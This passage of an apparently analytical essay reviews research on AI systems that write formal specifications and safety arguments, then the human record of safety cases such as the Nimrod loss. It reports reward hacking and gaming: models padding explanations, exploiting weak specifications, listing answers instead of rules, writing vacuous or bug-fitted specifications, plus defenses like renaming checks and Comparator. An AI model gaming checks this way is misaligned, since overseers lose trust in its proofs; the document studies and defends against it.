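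The model learned to add irrelevant features to its explanations. Its score from the checker reached 0.940, while its true score, which also penalises irrelevant features, fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A typical padded explanation cited eight features when only three had determined the outcome. The word count did not grow, so a reviewer watching for long answers would have missed the change. When Arunkumar and colleagues used the true score as the reward instead, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905. Training against a checker therefore doesn't have to make explanations worse, but it did here because the checker ignored relevance.

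Ten further runs that varied the model, the software and other settings reproduced the direction of the effect but not its size. The checker lowered the model's true score in all ten, by more than two standard errors in seven. The drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the padding model on real public access policies that it had never seen. It still padded its explanations but got the highest combined score of any version. The combined score averages precision with recall, the share of the real reasons that an explanation includes. The model cited nearly everything, so its recall was 0.965, which outweighed its poor precision. A company that graded safety cases with a single blended score could miss the same fault.

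### Programs rewarded for passing a verifier

When a formal verifier provides the reward, there is no doubt about whether a claim has been checked. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in the verification language Dafny. Each task supplied a specification and left the program blank. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, but any program that altered the specification or switched off the verifier received 0.

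On 265 tasks kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% of the maximum to a peak of 58.1%, and ended at 53.9%. Because of the partial credit, the peak means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. Tan then read the outputs for the five test tasks that the software had logged in full. In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned zero. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a function that already calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. The verifier checked programs only against their specifications, so both counted as correct.

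Tan calls this specification hacking. It was not drift, because the model had no control over the specifications. The weak statements were already in the data, and training taught the model to exploit them. Five tasks out of 265 do not show how much of the rise came from exploiting weak statements.

To repair the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade every Dafny task in a larger collection for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away and how hard the task was. Of 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. Among tasks from the source used in the first run, only 196 of 677 did. A new run on the filtered tasks started at 0.3%, reached 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end. Not all of the difference from the first run should be attributed to specification hacking, because the filter also removed easy tasks, the new set drew on more sources, and the model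 had to write its answers in a different format. Tan later got 31.1% of the filtered test tasks to verify, using a larger model that had up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages between attempts.

Tan's explanation for the weak results after filtering also suggests why easy claims have an advantage in training. The method generates eight attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between them, so with a simple pass-or-fail reward, a task on which all eight attempts get the same result teaches nothing. If each attempt passes with probability $p$, the chance that a task teaches the model something is

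$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is above 99% when $p$ is one half, but only about 8% when $p$ is one in a hundred. An author that picks its own claims would therefore learn mostly from claims it can already prove sometimes. It would get better at those first, even if the reward for a hard and important claim were just as large.

### Specifications that exclude too little

In a different experiment with Dafny, the model does decide what to claim. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a finished program and asked for a specification that the program provably meets. A vacuous specification, such as one that promises only that "true" will hold, is the easiest to prove.

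Huang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.05 for output that the software could read, 0.15 for compiling and 0.30 for verifying. With these rewards alone, a vacuous specification would have earned 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would have earned 0.20. As a precaution, they gave vacuous specifications zero. They report no run without this rule, so nobody knows how often the models would otherwise have written vacuous specifications.

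The remaining 0.50 depends on how much a specification rules out. Huang and colleagues ran each program on sample inputs, replaced the correct outputs with wrong ones, and counted how many wrong outputs the specification rejected. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, a weak specification might say only that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, it rejects 3 but allows 14 and 100. A specification that also requires the result to be in the list rejects all three.

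To see what each part of the reward did, they retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with parts removed:

| Reward for specifications | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 17.8% |
| Verification, without wrong outputs | 19.1% |
| Verification and wrong outputs | 22.2% |
| Wrong outputs, without a reward for verification | 29.4% |

In the second row, rewarding verification without testing what the specifications excluded didn't make them weaker. If anything, they became slightly stronger, which is evidence against a simple account of drift. However, the ban on vacuous specifications was apparently still in force and may have prevented the worst cases. In the last row, where training didn't reward passing the verifier, the model wrote specifications that rejected many wrong outputs, but fewer of them were provable than before training.

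Huang and colleagues found that grading specifications by strength worked better than using a pass mark, which gives full credit once a specification is provably at least as strong as a reference. At 7 billion parameters, training with the pass mark made specifications 44% more likely to verify, but the share of wrong outputs they rejected fell from 18.2% to 17.6%. In one example, a program searches a list for an item. The reference specification requires any match the program reports to be real, but sets no condition for reporting no match. It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. The specification from the model trained with the pass mark also covered a match at the first position, which was enough for full credit, and rejected five. The specification from their own model, trained on wrong outputs, covered every position and rejected all eight.

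### Lists in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle in which some trains go east and others go west. The models had to find a general rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks whether the proposed rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. A model can pass this check without finding a general rule by listing each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on). Every item on the list is true, but the list can't be used to predict the direction of any other train.

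To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. They then trained two copies of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps each. The copies differed only in whether the reward came from the ordinary verifier or the one with new names. When the ordinary verifier gave the reward, the scores from the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the score with new names levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. When the verifier with new names gave the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

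This shows, as directly as any published result, that training against a formal checker can lead a model to replace an informative statement with a true but useless one. The behavior took some time to appear, which is another reason not to read much into Amatya and colleagues' short run.

Helff and colleagues also tested released models that they had not trained. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano produced 184 answers that passed only under the old names, GPT-5 mini at its highest effort setting produced 59, and the full GPT-5 produced one. Older models such as GPT-4o, which the researchers believe OpenAI did not train with verifiable rewards, produced none. Two released Olmo-3 models trained with such rewards also produced none, so this training does not always lead to such answers. A later version with longer training produced 13 across all 1,000 puzzles.

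The lists appeared mainly in difficult puzzles. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 in the easier half of the puzzles and 458 in the harder half. Some lists were disguised, such as one that GPT-5 wrote as a general rule, under which a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, or the next. Similarly, in Amatya and colleagues' examples, the model wrote about garden designers in general when it knew nothing about the one in question. If AI systems behaved the same way when writing safety cases, filler would be most common for the hazards that are hardest to argue about, which are often the ones a reviewer most needs to hear about.

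### How much freedom each model had

The experiments can be compared by what the model was free to choose.

| Study | What the model chose | What earned reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Every claim in its answer to a set question | Claims with support on the web | True statements with less bearing on the question |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | The reasons it gave for a decision | Reasons sufficient for the decision | Irrelevant reasons alongside the real ones |
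| Helff and colleagues | The rule it proposed | Right answers for the given trains | Lists of answers in place of rules |
| Huang and colleagues | The specification of a given program | Verification, plus wrong outputs rejected | No weakening, with vacuous specifications banned |
| Tan | The program only | Verification against a fixed specification | Trivial programs where specifications were weak |

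Chen and colleagues' model had the most freedom and came closest to an author writing a safety case, since it could say anything about the subject at any length. However, its claims were checked with a web search and a language model rather than a proof checker. Huang and colleagues' models used a real proof checker but could describe only the program in front of them. No experiment lets a model decide which claims to make and then rewards it for the ones it proves. In all of these experiments, someone else also set the question. An AI writing a safety case has to work out for itself which hazards to discuss, so it has more room to drift than any of these models had.

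The training runs that showed filler, padding or lists all used small models, with four to eight billion parameters. A stronger model could prove more of the claims that matter and so need less filler, but it could also write filler that looks more relevant. Helff and colleagues' tests of released models give a little support to the first possibility, as the full GPT-5 used lists far less than its smaller versions. In the same tests, though, GPT-5 mini used no lists at low effort and dozens at high effort, so more thinking made the problem worse in that model.

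### What the repairs depended on

Most of the repairs worked at least partly, and each of those added information that the original checker lacked. Renaming the trains shows whether a rule depends on their names. Testing a specification against wrong outputs shows which ones it fails to exclude, and listing all the minimal reasons shows which features are irrelevant. The researchers could calculate this information because the whole problem was defined in software.

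Parts of a safety case can be tested against known examples. If the company worries that an AI author will prove a weak version of the access claim, its engineers could write down requests that the access-control program must refuse, including one with two dots in the path. They could then give credit only for specifications that forbid granting these requests. A specification that covers only the first part of the path would fail this test.

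No such calculation can show whether the list of harms is complete, or how much a theorem about file access implies about the agent as a whole. For these, the company would need something like Chen and colleagues' relevance term, which relies on a judge's opinion. The weight given to that opinion matters a good deal, and Chen and colleagues set it at 0.1. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), another method for training factual writing, directly rewards the share of claims that a judge considers verifiable, which could cause drift. But it gives equal weight to whether the answer is relevant, so an answer made up entirely of verifiable filler loses as much on one term as it gains on the other.

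A heavier weight also increases the reward for exploiting the judge's errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training against a weaker and a stronger AI judge on medical and scientific questions, with a panel of other judges as the reference. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Even then, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the points that the stronger judge had newly credited. Arunkumar and colleagues got better results with a language model as judge, with a final true score of 0.865, about the same as with exact scoring. But their judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited. The program still determined whether those features mattered, and no program can do that for most of a safety case.

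Another possible fix is to reward coverage, which would discourage an author from leaving out whatever it can't support. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores an answer on whether its claims are true and on how much of a checklist of facts it includes. The checklist is based on what the original model could already state correctly. That is reasonable for general knowledge, but a list of hazards made the same way would leave out every hazard the model had not identified. An author could then cover the whole list and still miss an important hazard.

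The company might instead give credit for unproved claims too, so that proofs lose their advantage. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models earn reward for asserting that a statement is derivable or a program is correct, without a certificate and whether or not the assertion is true. Models trained this way can learn to bluff, but those better at producing checkable certificates bluff less. A company that stopped rewarding proofs to avoid filler could therefore end up with more false claims.

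## What AI systems prove when they write the formal statement themselves

In the training experiments, models learned from rewards that researchers designed. Other researchers have asked released AI systems to turn an intention into a formal statement, without training them further.

An AI system that writes its own formal statement can make it too strong or too weak. A statement that is too strong requires more than people meant, so it may be false or impossible to prove. One that is too weak requires less and is usually easier to prove. If the two mistakes are equally common, they are random error, and more capable models should make fewer of them. Drift would appear as a bias toward statements that are easier to prove. Greater capability might not remove this bias, because a system under pressure to produce proofs would still benefit from it.

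Either kind of mistake is hard to measure because, as Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*, only the user knows what was intended and can say whether a specification is right. Researchers therefore use test cases as a substitute, checking that a specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Such tests can catch mistakes that experts miss. For example, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, without repeats, but like the specification for sorting a list, it accepted an empty list whatever the input.

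### An assertion that cannot fail

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) gives an even emptier example. A program that merges overlapping intervals should first sort them by where they start, but a bug makes it sort them by where they end. Given the intervals 10–20 and 1–100, the program leaves them in that order, extends the first one to 100 and returns 10–100, losing the part from 1 to 10.

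A model asked to state what should hold after the sorting step might write `assert len(intervals) >= 0`. A list's length is never negative, so the assertion holds whether the program is buggy or correct, and its relevance ratio is exactly 1. A useful assertion would require each interval to start no later than the next. Here that means 10 ≤ 1, which is false, so the assertion exposes the bug.

Le-Anh and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, an assertion that the intervals do not overlap, placed before the program has merged them. This assertion fails on inputs the program handles correctly. They found both kinds of mistake when they asked Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open coding models, to insert assertions into correct programs. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, 90% of the assertions were valid code and 63% held when the correct program ran, but the assertions rejected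 only 26% of faulty versions of the programs. For the smallest, with 7 billion, the figures were 83%, 28% and 17%. These models wrote many assertions that were too weak, but they also wrote many false ones, which an attempt to make proofs easier would not explain.

### Passing the verifier without saying much

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) studied specifications for 782 short Java methods. Each specification can have a precondition, which limits the inputs the method must handle, and a postcondition, which limits the results it may return. The study tested eleven published prompting set-ups with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as well as two older tools that use no language model. The best combination of prompting set-up and model produced specifications that passed verification for 68% of the methods in one collection and 38% in a larger one.

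Of the 14,936 specifications that passed the verifier, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they put no limit on the result. More than half of that group were the original program returned without any specification, which the verifier accepted because it had nothing to check. Another 5.6% came with altered code, so the verifier had checked a different program from the one in the task.

Misu and colleagues then tested every verified specification on right and wrong outputs. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Another 18.9% accepted every right output but rejected fewer than a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures are approximate, since two human raters agreed with the test's result on 67 of 100 specifications.

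One specification had a postcondition that was too weak and a precondition that was too strong. The method it described swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition required only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into "A" would have passed. The precondition excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

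Whether the models left out postconditions depended heavily on the prompt. Under two of the three families of prompts, about a third of the verified specifications had no postconditions, compared with 2.6% under the other family. The same six models wrote all the specifications, so a general tendency to omit postconditions cannot explain the difference.

Misu and colleagues also tried coding agents, which can run the verifier themselves and revise their work. On a harder set of 120 methods, OpenAI's Codex produced specifications that verified for 74% of the methods, but only 25% passed the test on right and wrong outputs. With a second tool that scored its specifications on a separate set of tests, 69% verified and 41% passed. So without that tool, Codex had submitted weaker specifications than it could write for some methods. That looks like drift, but the tool also identified the clause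 that was too weak, which Codex may not have detected on its own. The tool reduced verification more for Anthropic's Claude Code, from 68% to 45%, while the share that passed rose only from 23% to 28%, which could be chance.

### Specifications bent to fit a faulty program

All the Java methods were correct, so a specification that described what the code did was unlikely to be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. They gave each program and its English requirement to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with extended reasoning switched off, and asked for a specification without saying which programs were wrong. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, because the program does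 not do what the requirement asks.

For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a specification that was valid and caught the error. Most of the other specifications were not valid code, failed verification for some other reason or were too complex to classify. But some wrong programs passed verification. Wang and colleagues classed some of the specifications for these programs as weak and others as misled, meaning that they describe the faulty behaviour as the requirement.

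Suppose the company's access-control program has the two-dots bug and grants any request whose path begins with the workspace's name. A weak specification might require only that the program either grant or refuse each request. A misled one would require it to grant a request exactly when the path begins with the workspace's name. The misled specification is precise and would rule out almost every other program, but it includes the bug.

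Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for every model:

| Model | Correct programs that verified | Wrong programs that verified | Misled | Weak | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 48 | 35 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 36 | 33 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 27 | 6 | 6.9 |

A program assigned these labels from test runs, and they agreed only moderately with human labels. But when people classified a sample of 150 specifications, they also found more misled (48) than weak (27).

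The last column, calculated from the counts, gives the relevance ratio for the claim "this program meets its specification" when the same AI wrote the specification. For GPT-5.4-mini, a successful proof multiplies the odds that the program is right by only 1.6. Wang and colleagues also ran HoarePrompt, in which the model reasons about the program in ordinary English and then gives a verdict. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt's approval was better evidence that the program was right than a machine-checked proof for all three models, with ratios of about 3 for each of the two weaker models and 14 for GPT-5.5.

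The wrong programs that passed verification were mostly simple. Among 72 wrong programs with no branches or loops, GPT-5.4-mini's specifications let through 29 (40%) and GPT-5.5's let through 9. Among the 307 wrong programs with nested loops, GPT-5.4-mini's let through 4 and GPT-5.5's let through none. The verifier could prove almost nothing about nested loops, even for correct programs, and this is much of the reason the overall rates were low. With stronger provers, more faulty programs might pass unless the specifications also improved.

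One example suggests why a model would copy the code into its specification. A contest problem defines a series of diamond shapes in which the first is a single cell and each later one adds every cell that shares a side with the one before. The program should return the number of cells in the $n$th shape, and it correctly returns $2n(n-1)+1$. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it specified that the result must equal $2n(n-1)+1$, which the verifier proved at once. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the shapes step by step, as the problem does. This specification is a better check of whether the program is right, but proving it needs an induction that the verifier couldn't do automatically. Across the three models, 22.7% of the specifications for correct programs verified when the model saw only the code, and 18.5% when it also saw the requirement.

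Letting a model revise its specification did not reliably make the specification drift toward whatever the code does. In Wang and colleagues' procedure, the model first works out the requirement, then revises its specification using the verifier's messages. It may stop with a failed proof if an AI judge considers the specification faithful. The revision rounds raised the number of wrong programs caught from 220 to 291 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 204 to 257 for DeepSeek-v4-pro, but lowered it slightly for GPT-5.5, from 256 to 251.

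### Erdős problem 124

In one well-documented case from mathematics, an AI system proved an easier statement than the one people cared about. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, ran its AI system Aristotle on a Lean statement of problem 124. Within hours, Aristotle produced a proof that Lean accepted.

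The problem is about numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 in a given base. In base 3 these are the sums of different powers of 3, such as 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10. Choose several bases, each at least 3, and add together at most one such number from each. The problem asks whether the totals include every sufficiently large whole number, provided that the bases $d_1, \dots, d_r$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \ge 1$$

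The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

*Erdős Problem 124*, part of Google DeepMind's library of open problems stated in Lean, now lists two versions of the problem separately. In the easier version, each base can use all of its powers, including the zeroth, which is 1. In the harder version, each base can use only powers from some exponent $k \ge 1$ upward. The bases must also have no factor in common, because without the 1s a set of even bases could produce only even totals.

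The 1s make the problem short work. List the available powers of all the bases in order, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. A known result called Brown's criterion guarantees that sums of terms from such a list, using each term at most once, reach every positive whole number if the list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1. Take any power $x$ on the list. The powers of a base $d$ that are smaller than $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. Over all the bases, the smaller powers therefore add up to at least

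$$(x-1)\left(\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1}\right) \ge x-1$$

which is what the criterion needs. If the small powers are off limits, each base's total falls short by a fixed amount and this argument no longer works.

The harder version first appeared in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996). A year later, Erdős published the easier wording in two collections of problems that he wrote alone. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found the proof.

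Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked a forum of Lean users whether the result was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician active in formal proof, replied that someone should first confirm that the Lean statement matched what Erdős meant and that no one had already published a solution. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source, but called it the easier version, about as hard as a mathematics competition problem, and doubted that anyone had seriously tried it. Bloom also wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997. However, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Joseph Myers noted that the literal statement of an open problem can be much easier than the intended one, and suggested running AI systems on a whole library of formal statements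 and reporting every failure and misstated problem along with the successes.

Google DeepMind's library credits Aristotle with the easier version and records no solution to the harder one. This wasn't drift by Aristotle, because people had chosen the wording and written the Lean statement.

Lean could not have caught the flaw in Aristotle's result on Erdős problem 124 either, because Aristotle's reasoning was sound. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind graded 200 solutions that an AI system had proposed to Erdős problems, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". The paper presents complete Lean proofs as the remedy, but they prevent only the failures that come from faulty reasoning.

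### Definitions, checkers and statements written by hand

An AI that writes its own definitions has more ways to go wrong, because the meaning of a theorem depends on its definitions. Suppose an AI working on the access claim defines a "request" in Lean as the name of a file inside the workspace. The theorem that the program grants no request outside the workspace then follows from the definition, whatever the program does. Someone who read only the theorem would see nothing wrong with it. Assumptions can cause the same problem. A proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves a program's behaviour may assume that the program eventually stops, so it doesn't cover programs that hang.

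AI systems already write definitions for research problems. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes how mathematicians used the AI system Aristotle on a long-running collection of open problems in group theory. They first asked Aristotle to write the Lean definitions, then to state the problem with them, and only then to look for a solution. When choosing problems, they considered how much background theory Aristotle would need just to state each one. The resulting theorems depended on Aristotle's statements as well as its proofs, so someone had to check both. The mathematicians also had Aristotle draft an English version of each solution, which they prepared for the notebook's editors and the people who had proposed the problems.

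One defence is to write the statement by hand and have the AI write only the proof. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alexeev did this for Erdős problem 367 "to guard against AI exploits". Another defence is to harden the checker so that the AI cannot change the statement or anything it depends on.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Fifty of the formal statements came from Google DeepMind's library. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one for faithfulness to the original problem. Where the library offered several versions, Bloom picked the one that best represented the problem. Where the problem itself was vague, Bloom picked the question closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest.

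A program called Comparator then compares each submission with a trusted copy of the statement. The theorem and every definition it depends on must be identical to those in the trusted copy, so a system can't redefine a term to make the conjecture trivial. Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so a system can't assume the result as an axiom. It compiles the submission in a sealed environment, where malicious code can't alter the verdict, and runs the whole proof through Lean's core again.

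The models had no easier statement to prove instead, and most attempts failed. On a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 and four other models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more, including a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The protection depends on the accuracy of the statements, though, and for the 18 that an AI wrote, it depends on the reading of one mathematician, Bloom. He knows these problems better than almost anyone, but a company that wants a theorem about its own agent may have no such expert and no established statement to start from.

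### Which way the errors lean

Proved statements alone cannot show whether an author leans toward easy ones, because verification tends to remove statements that are too strong and keep those that are too weak. Suppose an AI drafts 100 statements, of which 80 are faithful, 10 are too strong and 10 are too weak. It proves 20 of the faithful statements, none of the strong ones and all of the weak ones. A third of the 30 proved statements are then too weak, even though the AI's drafts erred equally often in each direction.

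Keeping only what verifies can produce inadequate specifications even when the tool isn't trained on a reward. Houdini, one of the older tools that Misu and colleagues tested, fills in templates with a program's variables to produce many candidate conditions, then discards those the verifier refutes. Its specifications verified for 94% of the methods in the smaller collection and 67% in the larger one, more than any language model's, but only 2% in the smaller collection and almost none in the larger one were adequate. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 91% of the verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, which made the specification vacuous.

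A fair test for drift would therefore look at what a model writes before any verifier has filtered it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They asked six models to specify 164 small programming tasks in Rocq, another proof assistant, without requiring a proof that any program met the specification. They then had an AI prover try to show that each specification accepted the right outputs, and checked whether it also accepted wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications (28%) that passed. Invalid Rocq code was the main cause of failure, but the prover also limited the results, since only 50 of the 164 specifications written by human experts passed its check on right outputs.

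Across the six models, 107 specifications passed every test on right outputs, and the prover could not show that any of them accepted a wrong one. This is good evidence against a general tendency to write weak specifications. A specification that accepts everything would pass every test on right outputs, so if the models often wrote such specifications, the 107 should have included some. The evidence is limited because the tasks were simple, each came with only ten wrong outputs, and some rejections rest on an AI's judgment, not a proof.

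Wang and colleagues' results can't show whether errors tend to make specifications too weak or too strong. They counted a specification as correct if it was valid, failed verification on a wrong program and rejected enough of that program's wrong results. A specification so strict that it also rejected correct results would have met the same standard, so the study has no count of overly strong specifications to compare with the weak and misled ones.

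In mathematics, the pattern fits selection by difficulty at least as well as it fits a preference for easier claims. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier run in which an AI system tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Google DeepMind's library, all written by people. It settled nine statements, from seven problems. Four of the problems were clearly resolved, one of them by a stronger result than the problem required. For the other three, the system settled two of the three parts of one, a variant of another, and all but one reading of an ambiguous word in the third. A prover that tries everything will succeed more often on the easier parts, even if it has no preference for them.

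The data show many weak statements, and some written to fit the code, but they don't show that the models prefer such statements. Models that only had to describe a task rarely wrote empty specifications that passed the tests, while models whose work had to pass a verifier often did. Drift could explain this difference, but so could filtering by the verifier, and the studies also differ in their models, languages and tasks. To separate drift from filtering, researchers could give one model the same intentions twice, tell it in only one of the runs that it will have to prove what it writes, and grade every draft before running the verifier.

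## The record of safety arguments written by people

People who have to show that a system is safe may also favour claims that are easy to support, so drift in AI-written safety cases might be no worse than in human ones. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical research on whether safety cases make systems safer, and they name the shortage of public examples as one obstacle. The main study they discuss relies on a literature review and interviews. Nobody seems to have measured how often human-written safety cases contain irrelevant claims that are easy to support, so any baseline for comparison has to come from individual examples.

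### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

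The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems handed over its part with 40% of the hazards still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, carried both labels. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone. The ministry's team then graded the outstanding hazards and marked H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

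Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a box-ticking exercise. A long record of safe flight is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a design flaw gave the fleet a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year (an invented figure). The fleet would still have a $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%, chance of going 30 years without one, so the record would raise the odds that the fleet had no such flaw by a factor of only 1.8. The permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, and earlier flights provide little evidence about the danger it introduced. If only 15 of the 30 years count, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.35.

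In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults that the inquiry had found in military safety cases generally. Some cases were long because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give their reports a "thud factor". Many gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors tended to check the process instead of the substance. An earlier inquiry into a British rail crash had heard that auditors "chase paper trails" when they should be checking what happens on the ground. In another speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave warned that complying with long regulations can feel reassuring while distracting people from the problem.

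Two of these faults resemble drift. Authors who give every hazard equal space will fill most of a safety case with minor ones, which are presumably easier to close. Paying for bulk also rewards what a customer can measure instead of what the customer needs. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate safety arguments and spend little time making the system safe. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this diversion of effort.

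The failure over H73 was different, though. The safety case listed the hazard but left its analysis unfinished, and the ministry's team then falsely classed it as "Tolerable". That claim was directly relevant to whether the aircraft was safe, and anyone who had read the reports carefully could have questioned it. Nimrod is therefore better evidence of neglect and poor review than of drift.

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave also recommends a list of traps to avoid by the safety engineer Tim Kelly. One is a safety case with so much detail that it seems compelling even though it doesn't make an argument. Another is being too impressed by a diagram of the argument, since readers can't judge an argument's quality by the number of boxes.

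### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the method itself is partly to blame. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that there is always a way to make a case that something is safe, whether or not it is. People whose goal is to prove safety will concentrate on the evidence that helps them do so, which is a form of confirmation bias. If a team could produce an equally convincing safety case for an unsafe system, the fact that it has produced one has a relevance ratio of 1.

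Leveson also argues that software accidents usually come from flawed requirements, so a program proved to meet its specification can still be dangerous. Her slides describe a study that used her own hazard analysis method to look for ways an American missile defence system might launch by accident. The study found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended, so a proof that each component met its specification would not have ruled them out.

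The Nimrod inquiry's executive summary blames design flaws, the conduct of all three organisations involved, and years of budget cuts and reorganisation, so Leveson goes too far in saying that the inquiry put primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them in-house, shorten them and rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for risks instead of assuming safety. In 2017 he still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence has since rejected the idea of risk cases.

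Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, replied to a paper by Leveson in 2011. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he accepts that confirmation bias matters and says this is why British and Australian regulators challenge every offshore safety case so rigorously. Fixed rules do not avoid the problem, because they also rest on a claim about safety, that anyone who follows them will be safe. Wilkinson considers Nimrod a badly flawed example from which to judge safety cases. He also cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing one.

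Wilkinson's reply depends on who challenges the safety case. Nimrod also had an independent adviser, which signed without reading. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. If so, regulators cannot expect writers to remove the bias, though a good regulator can correct for it.

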